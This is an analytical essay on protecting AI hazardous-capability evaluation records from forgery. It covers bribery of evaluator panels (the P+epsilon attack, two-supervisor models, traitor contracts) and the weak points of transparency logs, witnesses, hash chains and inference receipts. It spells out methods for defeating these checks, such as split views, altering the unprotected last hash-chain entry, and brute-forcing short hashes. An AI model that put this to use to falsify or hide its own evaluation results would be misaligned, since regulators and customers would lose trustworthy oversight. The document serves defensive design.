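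Some losses should not count towards L. A forged record might discredit the whole panel and cost every evaluator $10 million in lost business, including those that refused to sign. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* analyses a similar situation on blockchains, where an attacker bribes miners who would all lose money if the attack succeeded. Eric Budish had argued that the bribes need not exceed the miners' expected losses from a successful attack. Newman shows that they can be lower still, because a small miner barely affects the outcome and bears little of the damage. The developer could exploit this by offering bribes to all seven evaluators. An evaluator that expects the other six to accept cannot save its $10 million by refusing, so only penalties that fall on the signers alone raise the bribe it would demand.

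The developer's gain also depends on the penalties it faces. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager, and find that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer. If a regulator adds a $25 million fine for failing the hazardous-capability test, a forged pass becomes worth $75 million and L has to exceed $15 million. A fine for bribery lowers the expected gain from forgery, because the developer pays it only if the forgery is discovered.

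The developer may bribe an evaluator with future contracts instead of a payment that an investigator could trace. It needs tests every year and would have given those contracts to somebody anyway, so the bribe costs it very little, and nobody has to say anything improper. The evaluator does have to trust the developer to remember the favour, which is easier if they have worked together for years.

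### A bribe that the developer may never have to pay

The developer might not have to pay for the signatures at all if evaluators earn their fees by agreeing with the majority, as in the Schelling games described earlier. Vlad Zamfir explains on the Ethereum Foundation's blog (2016) that a bribe changes a game's payoffs and can therefore change its equilibria. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an extreme case that Andrew Miller thought of. P is the usual reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

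Suppose each of the seven evaluators earns $100,000 if its score matches the majority's, and nothing otherwise. All of them have measured 31%. The developer promises $101,000 to every evaluator that reports 12%, but only if the majority reports 31%. The table shows what one evaluator earns.

| | It reports 31% | It reports 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Most others report 31% | $100,000 | $101,000, from the developer |
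| Most others report 12% | $0 | $100,000 |

Reporting 12% pays better in both rows. If all seven evaluators see this, the majority reports 12% and the developer owes nothing. The developer only has to convince them that it could pay, and $303,000 in escrow is enough for that because at most three evaluators can be in a losing minority. Buterin points out that the evaluators don't have to expect the attack to work, because the developer carries the risk of failure.

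In the comments on DanielVarga's *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), a reader doubted that lying is always best, because the game would then have only one equilibrium. For a panel of seven, the doubt is justified. If four evaluators report 31% and three report 12%, nobody gains by switching. The three liars earn $101,000 each. If one of the four honest evaluators joined them, 12% would become the majority score and that evaluator would still earn $100,000. In this equilibrium 31% wins, and the developer pays $303,000 without changing the result. But the developer can eliminate it by also promising $1 to everyone who reports 12% if 12% wins. Each honest evaluator would then gain a dollar by switching, and once all seven reported 12%, the attack would cost $7.

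#### What the attack needs

The evaluators must believe the promise. Buterin suggests that a briber could rely on its reputation, a trusted escrow agent or a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes three working programs of this kind, aimed at the validators who maintain Ethereum.

The developer must also be able to see how each evaluator voted, which is easy when evaluators sign their scores publicly. Secret ballots would make bribes harder to enforce, but they would hide who signed a false score. The ballots may not stay secret if some votes count for more than others. *B-Privacy* (2025) shows that the published totals of such votes often reveal individual ballots. For example, if three voters hold 1, 2 and 4 votes, a total of 5 in favour can only have come from the first and the third.

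Finally, the attack requires most evaluators to care only about money. Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness and has survived, possibly because enough miners are altruistic that no attacker can be sure of success. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024), a survey, still classes P + epsilon as theoretical.

#### Attempts to repair the vote

One of several repairs Buterin considers is to let the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in this one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But the attacker could actually pay for one distant round, and voters in all the earlier rounds would then have a reason to cooperate because they would expect that round to be corrupt.

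Paul Sztorc proposes taking larger deposits and putting more of each deposit at risk the closer the vote is. In a nearly even split, voters in the minority lose their entire deposits. With deposits of $200,000, the developer would have to promise to pay each liar slightly more than $300,000 if the lie lost, and show that it had about $900,000. This keeps out poor attackers, but a developer with $50 million to gain could easily find the money and would still expect to get it all back.

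The voters could also agree to split, with just over half telling the truth and the rest collecting the bribe. This is the four-against-three equilibrium with more voters. Buterin objects that each truthful voter can earn more by joining the bribed side, so the agreement fails.

A simpler defence is to stop the panel from deciding which of its own members told the truth. Suppose evaluators earn $100,000 whatever they report, and a trusted back-checker repeats half of the tests and takes the $200,000 deposit of anyone it catches signing a false score. Lying then costs an evaluator $100,000 on average, even if all seven lie. The developer again has to pay for every signature, at a total price of k × L.

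### Votes that anyone can buy

Two blockchain systems show what can happen when voting power depends on money. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, uses a service called UMA to settle its bets. According to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond, and others can challenge the proposal. If they do, UMA token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes.

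In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The market's estimate of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although neither side had announced an agreement. The token holders then voted "yes". The news site ForkLog repeated a claim that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, or 25% of the votes. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* instead points to a single account with about 1.3 million tokens, and says nobody seems to have made a large profit. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack.

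A holder with 25% of the votes cannot decide a vote alone, so many others must also have voted "yes". But with that holder's support, "yes" needed only a third of the remaining votes, while "no" needed two thirds. Voters who want to end up with the majority have a reason to follow a block that size, even without a bribe.

Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket promised clearer rules, and in August 2025 UMA began letting only approved accounts propose outcomes for Polymarket. This makes premature proposals less likely, but token holders still vote on disputes, so a large holder has as much influence over those votes as before.

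#### Bittensor: a few wallets with most of the stake

Bittensor is closer to a panel of evaluators. It is divided into subnets, each devoted to one kind of AI task, where "miners" perform the task and "validators" score their work. Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the tokens they and their backers have deposited. To limit inflated scores, Bittensor cuts each score to the highest level supported by validators with at least half of the stake. Suppose one validator holds 55% of the stake and gives a miner 12 points, while six others give it 31. Bittensor cuts all six scores to 12. If each of the seven validators had one vote instead, it would take four colluders to pull the median down to 12.

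*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how concentrated stake was in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held enough stake for a 51% majority.

These percentages are hard to convert into a number of colluders because they include miners' wallets, one person can own several wallets, and a validator's stake may belong to many backers. In Lui and Sun's single-day snapshots, the typical share needed for a majority was about 1% to 2%. A subnet has at most 256 participants, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), so that share of a full subnet would be three to five wallets.

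Validators' earnings also depended much more on their stake than on how well their scores agreed with other validators' scores. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.5 for agreement. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if a few large validators set the consensus.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. But the simulation keeps all tokens in their original wallets. A large holder could split its tokens among many wallets, each below the cap, and regain much of its influence.

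The measurements may also be out of date. On 13 February 2025, the day after the data end, Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. Now the stake in each subnet determines its share, and many subnets have their own tokens. In March 2026, the tokens of 128 subnets were worth about $1.4 billion, or $10.9 million per subnet on average. If votes were proportional to token holdings, half the votes in an average subnet would cost about $5.5 million at that price. Buying that many tokens would raise the price, but the attacker could sell them afterwards.

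Neither system closely resembles seven named institutions with one vote each. UMA's voters had no test to run and were arguing about what counted as an agreement. In both systems, voters can stay anonymous and anyone can buy more votes on an exchange. If a scandal lowers the token's price, all the holders share the loss, whereas an institution that signs a false score damages its own reputation. Seats on a regulator's panel aren't sold on an exchange, but a developer could buy a testing company that already has one, so the regulator should suspend any evaluator that changes owners.

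### Setting two evaluators against each other

Economists have studied bribery among a principal, a supervisor who reports to the principal, and an agent who can pay the supervisor to lie. Here the principal is the regulator, the supervisor is an evaluator and the agent is the developer. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit Jean Tirole with the first such analysis, in 1986, but his model allowed for only one supervisor. In that case the regulator has to match the largest bribe the developer would pay to avoid a truthful report, which here is $50 million.

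In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, two supervisors are sent at the same time. If their reports agree, neither is rewarded or punished. If they disagree, the honest supervisor proves its case with evidence and collects a reward, while the liar is punished, possibly with prison instead of a fine. The developer has to bribe both evaluators, so it can offer each at most $25 million. Suppose the reward and the punishment are each worth $26 million. The table shows the first evaluator's gain or loss on top of its normal fee.

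| First evaluator | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | $0 | $26 million |
| Lies | −$1 million | $25 million |

Telling the truth is better in both columns, so both evaluators do it and the regulator never has to pay the reward. The regulator must still be able to pay it. In the model, a truthful report lets the principal recover the agent's gain, which covers the reward. But a regulator that stops a release recovers nothing unless it also fines the developer.

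The model also assumes that supervisors observe the truth without error, so it suits a dispute over whether a result is 12% or 31% better than one over whether it is 19% or 22%. It further assumes that the supervisors don't communicate. Kofman and Lawarrée find this reasonable when the principal can choose from a very large pool, but they acknowledge that collusion is more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. The assumption fits AI evaluators less well, because they are few and will meet often.

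#### Sending the second evaluator only sometimes

Two full tests are expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the second evaluator could be sent only some of the time. Suppose the regulator sends one in half of the cases where the first evaluator reports that the system is safe. Neither evaluator knows whether it is the first or the second. The reward for exposing a lie is $45 million.

If both evaluators accept bribes, the developer pays 1.5 bribes on average, so it can afford up to $33.3 million for each. An evaluator that expects the other to lie has a one-in-three chance of being second and able to claim the reward. That chance is worth $15 million on average, so the evaluator will accept any bribe above that amount. A larger punishment doesn't change this, because neither evaluator is punished when both lie. If the punishment is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which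 both refuse, but the evaluators earn more in the one where both accept.

Kofman and Lawarrée solve the problem by telling the second evaluator its position only some of the time. Telling both evaluators their positions does not solve it. An evaluator that knows it is second also knows that the first has lied, and can collect $45 million by reporting the lie. The developer cannot match that reward after bribing the first evaluator, so the first evaluator has a reason to fear the punishment.

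In the example, if the regulator informs the second evaluator half the time, their formulas require a punishment worth more than $105 million. Few testing organisations could pay such a fine, so the threat would have to include something like prison for the people responsible.

Preventing all bribery may also cost more than it is worth. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. Any reward for refusing a bribe also goes to honest auditors, who would have refused anyway. The principal must weigh that cost against the weaker deterrence from tolerating some corruption.

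### Paying the first colluder to confess

Colluders can try to make their agreement binding, and a regulator can try to make betraying it profitable. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyzes both strategies in a setting where a client pays two cloud companies to run the same computation. The companies are tempted to skip the work and return the same invented answer. If their answers differ, a trusted arbiter repeats the computation.

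Suppose each company earns $100,000 for a job that costs it $40,000, and deposits $300,000. The arbiter charges $250,000. Under the "Prisoner's contract", a company caught lying loses its deposit, and its honest partner receives what is left after the arbiter's fee. An honest company whose partner lies therefore makes $110,000, compared with $100,000 if it had lied too. Dong and colleagues prove that both companies will be honest if the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the arbiter's fee, a total of $290,000 here.

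The companies can defeat this with a secret "Colluder's contract". The ringleader pays its partner $20,000, and each deposits $400,000 that it forfeits to the other if it breaks the pact, which makes honesty cost more than lying.

The client responds with a "Traitor's contract", which protects the first company to report the pact. The traitor waits for the ringleader to sign, informs the client, and then joins the pact. It submits the agreed lie in public, so it doesn't break the pact, and gives the client the correct answer in private. The client then calls the arbiter, compensates the traitor for its lost deposit and pays it a reward. Anyone who reports a pact that did not lead to cheating must pay the arbiter's fee.

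| Outcome | Ringleader | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Both lie under the pact | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Both lie and the partner reports it | −$320,000 | $130,000 |

A company invited into a pact does best by joining it and reporting it. Both companies can foresee this, so neither proposes a pact. Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum, and each contract cost less than $1 in fees.

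Dong and colleagues make several assumptions that would not hold for the hazardous-capability test. As in refereed delegation, the arbiter has to be able to repeat the computation exactly, which rules out a closed model unless the developer cooperates. The analysis also excludes bribes from outsiders. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit if a company could gain from another source, but here the amounts would be much larger. If the developer promised each of five evaluators $10 million for a forged record, a traitor would give up that money by reporting, so the reward for reporting would have to exceed $10 million. To fund it from the deposits of the other four, the regulator would have to collect more than $2.5 million from each evaluator.

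#### How likely somebody is to talk

Even if each of five colluders has only a 10% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

But the five decisions are unlikely to be independent. The developer chooses whom to approach, and will prefer evaluators that depend on it and trust one another. The evaluators' decisions also affect each other. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model with an occasional second supervisor, it is sensible for each supervisor to accept a bribe if the other accepts and to refuse if the other refuses. Rewarding the first evaluator to confess strengthens this effect, because an evaluator that expects a colleague to confess will hurry to do so first. Some plots will therefore produce several confessions and others none.

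Suppose that in four plots out of five the colluders trust one another completely and nobody reports. In the remaining plots, each colluder reports with probability 0.5. The average probability that a colluder reports is still 0.1, but the chance of exposure is only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 19%.

This greatly changes the fine needed for deterrence. If exposure cancels the $50 million gain and adds a fine, and the bribes cost nothing, the fine has to exceed $72 million when the chance of exposure is 41%, and $208 million when it is 19%. If all five always made the same decision, the chance would be 10% and the fine would have to exceed $450 million.

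Offering the reward to individual employees would increase the number of people who might report the forgery. If three people at each of the five evaluators had to know about it, and each reported it independently with probability 0.1, the chance of exposure would rise to 79%. The real figure would be lower, because colleagues are even less independent of each other than separate organisations are. But an employee who is about to leave has less reason than their employer to protect its next contract.

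## Outside witnesses and public logs of evaluation records

An employee or a back-checker can expose a false record only after seeing it, so a developer that shows two audiences different records is fairly safe as long as they never compare them. A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add records but cannot change or delete existing ones without getting caught. If everyone accepts only records on the list, the developer has to put the false one there, where anyone can find it.

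### Eight records under one hash

Suppose a log holds eight evaluation records, and the third is "System A solved 155 of 500 tasks". The operator arranges them in a Merkle tree, as Verde does with its lists of operations, so that a single root hash covers all eight. Let h3 and h4 be the hashes of the third and fourth records, h34 the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up the tree.

A customer who has the third record wants to confirm that it is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The customer then takes four steps:

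1. Hash the record to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the logged record contained 60 instead of 155, the result would not match. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof, so a log with a million records needs a proof of 20 hashes.

The operator can also use a consistency proof to show that it has only added to the log. Suppose the log had six records last week and has eight today. Last week's root combined h1234 with h56. Today's root combines h1234 with h5678, which is made from h56 and h78. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The first two must give last week's root, and all three must give today's. If the operator had changed the third record since last week, no value of h1234 would fit both roots.

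Finally, the operator signs a log head, a short statement that gives the log's name, the number of records and the root. Anyone who kept last week's head can ask for a consistency proof to catch a rewritten record.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can keep two logs under one name, a form of equivocation called a split view. For example, the third record might be 155 in the regulator's version and 60 in the customers' version. Both versions grow without any deletions, so every proof either audience requests will be valid. Two signed heads with the same number of records but different roots would prove the fraud, but someone has to compare them.

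Witnesses compare a log's heads before readers rely on them. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness signs a new head only after checking a consistency proof against the heads it has already signed for that log. An honest witness that has signed a head with the regulator's version of the third record will therefore never sign one with the customers' version.

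One honest witness can show that a log only grows, but only to readers who rely on that witness. If the regulator trusts one witness and the customers trust another, the operator can show each witness a different version, and both will sign in good faith. Readers therefore need a common list of witnesses and a quorum. If five of seven witnesses must sign, the operator needs at least three corrupt witnesses to get two conflicting versions signed (2k − n, as for evaluators).

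| Attack on a log with a 5-of-7 witness rule | Corrupt witnesses needed | Who else must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Show two audiences different versions | 3 | The log's operator |
| Enter a false score | 0 | Whoever signs the evaluation record |
| Stop new records from being accepted | 3, or none if the operator refuses to add them | Nobody, or the operator |

Someone can log a false score without corrupting a witness, because witnesses don't read the records. They would sign a head even if the log contained both "155 of 500" and "60 of 500" for the same test. The log only guarantees that everybody can find both entries, so people or programs called monitors still have to search it for suspicious ones.

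The developer could also put the false record in an obscure log that no monitor reads. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source project that builds transparency logs, warns about this. Even honest, well-known witnesses are not enough if the record can be in any log, because readers and monitors have to agree on which logs and signing keys count. A regulator should therefore name the log as well as the witnesses.

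A witness only has to compute a few hashes to check a consistency proof, whereas running the hazardous-capability test cost $40,000 in the earlier example. A designer can therefore afford to include many more witnesses than evaluators.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

The single-relay problem arose on the web long before it arose in AI testing. When a browser connects to a bank, it must verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates to confirm this. Browsers trust many authorities, and any one of them can normally sign a certificate for any website.

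In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates for Google and many other sites. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found at least 531 false certificates. Somebody had used the one for Google to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public. The public learned of it in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's own sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

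Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates, and published its specification in 2013. An authority can still sign a false certificate, but Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018, so an attacker who wants to use a false one has to publish it where the website's owner can find it.

In September 2015, Google found in the public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Investigators later found many more improper certificates, and browser makers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

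The logs have been less useful when nobody checked them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. An AI developer's false record could go unnoticed in a log for just as long, especially since there is no obvious counterpart to the website's owner. The developer knows the true score but has no reason to expose its own false record.

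Logs also fail without an attack. In 2021, a single flipped bit in a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert meant that its contents permanently no longer matched its signed root, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a log section that the company retired more recently because of a software bug. In March 2026, Chrome rejected a group of Cloudflare's logs over intermittent outages, according to a reply in the discussion Vasily (2026) began in *Static CT Logs*. An accident can look like fraud from outside, and a log of AI tests would need a rule for moving its records to a replacement without letting the operator drop any.

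Certificate Transparency doesn't depend on witnesses. Chrome accepts a certificate once logs from at least two operators have signed a promise to include it, usually within a day. Hiding a false certificate from the public therefore requires a corrupt authority and two corrupt log operators. This works because a few browser makers decide which logs count, and their browsers can automatically reject certificates. AI test results have no such gatekeeper. A regulator could become one by refusing unlogged records, but customers who read a score in an advertisement would still have no software to check it.

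### Who the witnesses are

Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed witnesses on a far larger scale in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016). In their system, CoSi, an authority must send each statement to a large group of witnesses before users will accept it. Each witness checks what it can and signs. Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow, so the witnesses form a tree, and each one combines the signatures from the branches below it and passes the result up. The user receives one compact signature and can verify it offline.

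In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds, so a very large quorum is technically practical. The tests did not establish whether thousands of independent organisations would run witnesses, and today's networks are far smaller.

*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first policy Sigsum has published for real use. A policy lists the logs and witnesses a reader trusts and the quorum of witnesses that must sign. This one has two logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by the same two companies and Tillitis. Rudberg points out that all three companies have the same parent. A single owner could therefore compromise both logs and all three witnesses. Sigsum plans to publish new policies as more independent witnesses become available.

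The quorum rules in use also tend to be simple majorities, which give little protection against split views. One of Sigsum's test policies requires two of three witnesses, and so does an example on a poster from KTH, a university in Stockholm. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the operator needs only one corrupt witness to show two versions of the log. On the poster, Glasklar runs both the log and one of the witnesses, so it could do this without an accomplice. It could show one version to the second witness and another to the third, and have its own witness sign both. An operator would also need only one corrupt witness under a 3-of-5 rule, which Rudberg gives as an example, but would need three under a 4-of-5 rule.

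Requiring every witness to sign has the same drawback as requiring every evaluator. On the Sigsum mailing list (Sigsum, 2025), a user asked whether to require all five witnesses instead of three. The reply was that the policy should also work for the next software release, when one witness might be offline.

Google's TrustFabric team has built a small device, the ArmoredWitness, that volunteers can plug in and leave running. According to transparency.dev, custodians were running 15 of them, but the devices formed one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates the network. Fifteen signatures from these devices protect against a dishonest custodian or a stolen device, but much less against a mistake in the shared software or a dishonest instruction from the team. TrustFabric tries to limit these risks by publicly logging the devices' software updates.

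Other witnesses are still largely experimental. IPng Networks runs one for testing and one for staging, the last trial stage before full service. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that failures don't page anyone. A transparency.dev page about TrustFabric's cloud-based witnesses says the team is still preparing one for production. Log operators can ask all these organisations for signatures through shared lists at the Witness Network, but a listing does not oblige any reader to require those signatures.

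Sigstore, a widely used service for signing software, keeps a public log of signatures. OmniWitness, an earlier TrustFabric network, watched that log among others. A witness's signature protects only readers whose software checks for it, so the number of witnesses watching a log is a poor guide to how many an attacker has to corrupt.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a more general framework called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). An issuer signs a statement, for example about a piece of software, and registers it with a transparency service. The service returns a receipt, an inclusion proof that readers can check. An evaluation record could be such a statement. The receipt shows only that the record is in the version of the log that the service used, so readers still need witnesses or some other way to compare versions.

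### The last entry of a hash chain

Many systems that log AI agents' actions use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses one to record whether independent checks accepted an agent's work. The paper proves that a reader who checks the chain will detect a change to any entry except the last, as long as the attacker cannot rewrite the later entries.

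A hash chain does not protect its newest entry. Suppose a relay keeps a chain of test results and has just added System A's 155 out of 500 as entry 40. If it changes 155 to 60 before adding entry 41, there is no later hash to reveal the change, and entry 41 will then include a hash that matches the false figure. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, the last entry holds the final verdict on a run, so an attacker who wants a failure to look like a success would change that entry.

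An outside copy of the latest hash can reveal that the end of the chain was cut off, just as it can reveal a rewrite of the whole chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a hash left on an operator's screen weak, one in an append-only build log better, and one signed by a service that the agent can't access better still. Their verification program accepts such a hash and checks it separately from the chain. It also compares the number of recorded attempts with the number claimed, because a chain with its end cut off looks like a valid shorter chain. The program reports failure whenever it can't carry out a check, including when evidence is missing.

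*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) automates the copying. It divides an agent's activity into periods called epochs, builds a Merkle tree over each one, and publishes a hash on a blockchain. The hash also links the epoch to the previous one. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was published. If each epoch lasts an hour, a relay would have up to an hour to replace 155 with 60, so an important test should end with an immediate copy.

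Its Merkle tree also has a small flaw. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the software repeats the last one to fill the gap. An epoch with three entries therefore has the same root as an epoch with four in which the third appears twice, so a reader cannot tell from the root alone how many entries there were. A careful reader of the entries themselves would notice the repetition, because they carry sequence numbers. Certificate Transparency avoids the problem by allowing uneven trees.

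### AIREP's three levels of evidence

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) is an experimental protocol for recording decisions made by or about an AI system while it is running, such as blocking an output or stopping an action. It keeps separate records of the decision, the instruction that carries it out, the action taken and the effect observed, so that a record of an order to stop a system is not mistaken for evidence that it stopped. Each record also lists what it does not cover.

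Abak defines three levels of assurance, which are just as useful for test results.

| Level | What a reader can confirm | What a dishonest relay could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The record has the right form and its hashes match | Invent an entire chain, or copy somebody else's name |
| Authenticated | The holder of a key that the reader accepts signed the record | Sign 60 instead of 155, or cut off the end of the chain |
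| Witnessed | An outside witness also signed the latest hash, the length of the chain and the time | Sign a false score before the witness sees it |

A relay can't promote its own records. The reader decides which keys to accept. A witness must have a different key, have a different identity, and appear on the reader's list as independent. Abak requires all three because one person can hold several keys. If missing information prevents a check, the record stays at the lower level.

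Even the highest level does not prevent split views. Abak acknowledges that a compromised or dishonest witness can sign two conflicting versions of a chain, and that AIREP cannot detect this without outside help. Observers would have to compare what they received, or rely on several witnesses or an audited transparency log. AIREP also lets each reader choose which witness to accept, so a relay may not need a corrupt witness if the regulator accepts one witness and customers accept another. A transparency log without a common quorum has the same gap.

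Abak also describes an add-on for AI evaluations that reads results from LightEval, a testing tool from Hugging Face. It hashes the result files and packages the hashes with a description of the test. It records the state of a run separately from its result, so a test that nobody ran cannot count as a pass. But the user fills in whether the evaluator was independent and what access the evaluator had, so those entries are only as reliable as the user.

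So far the evidence that AIREP works comes mostly from its own developer. One outsider wrote software that creates records in an older version of AIREP. Another wrote software that checks records in the current version, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. Abak traces the mismatch to a wrong expected result in the test material. Nobody has yet shown that independently written programs for creating and checking records in the current version work together.

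### Receipts for single answers

Two proposals submitted to the IETF cover units smaller than a test result. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each answer a model gives inside an enclave. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a simpler receipt that records whether a service allowed a request to reach a model.

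| | Tsyrulnikov's receipt | Chueayen's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Software inside an enclave | The organisation that runs the service |
| Hashes it contains | The model, the request, the answer and the enclave's attestation | The request, and optionally the previous receipt |
| Special hardware | Required to prove where the software ran | Not required |
| Public log | Left to a later version | Left to other systems |

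Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit. The IETF has not endorsed either, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it. They have much less standing than SCITT, whose architecture the IETF has published as RFC 9943. Chueayen names two more drafts on receipts for AI agents and machine decisions, so a regulator that picked a format now would have to guess which will survive.

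Tsyrulnikov's receipt is more useful for the hazardous-capability test because it ties an answer to a model. The developer would return 500 answers, each with a receipt. Any evaluator could check that the answers it graded match the hashes and that every receipt names the same model. The receipts contain no grades, so the total of 155 still depends on the evaluator.

The current version also attests only to the main processor, which leaves a large part of the computation uncovered because large models run mostly on graphics chips. Tsyrulnikov warns that a receipt is not evidence that a graphics chip was running in a protected mode. The software in the enclave itself reports the model's hash, so the reader has to inspect that software to be sure it loaded the model it named.

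Chueayen's receipt doesn't contain a hash of the answer, so it could not support a score, but it could help explain one. If System A solved only 60 tasks through the official endpoint, signed receipts might show that a filter had blocked 95 of the requests before they reached the model. Chueayen says that a valid receipt proves only what the key holder asserted, so the signer could still lie.

The optional link to the previous receipt has the same problem with the last entry. It also doesn't constrain an issuer that leaves the link out of some receipts. Both authors leave it to outside systems to establish when a receipt existed and whether any are missing.

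### A log built for benchmark figures

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) applies the same structures to published benchmark figures. Its benchmarks measure the speed and accuracy of graphics chips, not the abilities of AI systems, but the problem is similar because readers cannot repeat a measurement without the equipment.

Every figure in the paper refers by hash to a calculation, such as a median, which refers by hash to the raw measurements. A program that needs no special hardware recomputes the archive's hashes, repeats the calculations and reports any mismatch. The paper puts its 70 figures in a Merkle tree, so a reader can check one with seven hashes, without downloading the other 69.

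An evaluation record could work the same way. The "31%" would refer to a count of 155 passes, which would refer to 500 grades and then to 500 transcripts. If the relay reported 60% for 500 grades that contain 155 passes, anyone with the grades could catch it. But the relay could still falsify 95 of the grades, and finding those would require regrading the transcripts.

Alpay and Başaran run the same calculation on two graphics cards, which return identical results, and claim that the second card is a witness that prevents the producer from showing two histories to two readers. In the terms used here, the second card is an evaluator because it repeats the work. It keeps no record of earlier log heads, so it would not detect a second version of the archive. The same people also control both cards.

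Their checks make it hard to pass off a wrong matrix product as right, but do not support their claim that a producer cannot fabricate a reported number. No hash or algebraic check can show whether the producer measured a speed or typed it in. Most buyers of a graphics chip care about speed, and the two cards differed by 2.56% on one speed test although their results were identical. An evaluator with the same weights can at least measure an AI test score again.

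An experiment by Alpay and Başaran shows that counting confirmations can be misleading. To check a matrix product with little computation, a device multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. When the vector was known in advance, Alpay and Başaran could alter the product by 50% of its size and still pass the check. Four devices that used known vectors all accepted the false product. The attack failed when the vector was calculated from a hash of the claimed product, because the producer then had to commit to a product before learning the vector.

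### What a log of hashes gives away

A public log of hazardous-capability tests can't contain the tasks or the transcripts, because they might help someone cause harm. The log can hold hashes instead, while the records stay with the developer or the evaluators. Sigsum enforces this by accepting only signed hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* also stores the full content of an agent's actions separately from the short entries in its chain, but those entries still show which tools the agent used and when.

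Even so, an outsider can guess a short record from its hash, just as with a bare score. A record that adds only a date within a known year and one of ten possible system names to the score has 10 × 365 × 501, or about 1.8 million, possible values. An ordinary computer can try them all within seconds. Abak and Chueayen both warn about this.

Adding a long random string prevents this, as in any commitment. AIREP's core format doesn't include one, and Abak cautions against substituting a different kind of hash without saying so, because readers would misunderstand what the hash means. Chueayen suggests a hash that depends on a secret key, but outsiders without the key can't check it.

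The entries also reveal when and how often tests take place. Certificate logs have exposed the names of unannounced products because companies requested certificates for them before launch. A burst of entries signed by seven known evaluators would suggest to competitors that a developer was about to release a system. Submitting entries at a fixed hour or adding dummy entries would obscure the pattern, but would also make it harder for monitors to spot a missing test.

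A hash is useful later only if somebody still has the original record and the random string. If the developer holds the only copy and an investigator asks for it three years later, the developer can say that it lost the file. The log would show that a record existed but not whether the result was 31% or 12%. Each evaluator should therefore keep its own copy, and the regulator could require an encrypted copy. The key to that encrypted copy could be split among the seven evaluators so that any five can open it together. Any three could then keep it closed by refusing, and any five could leak it.

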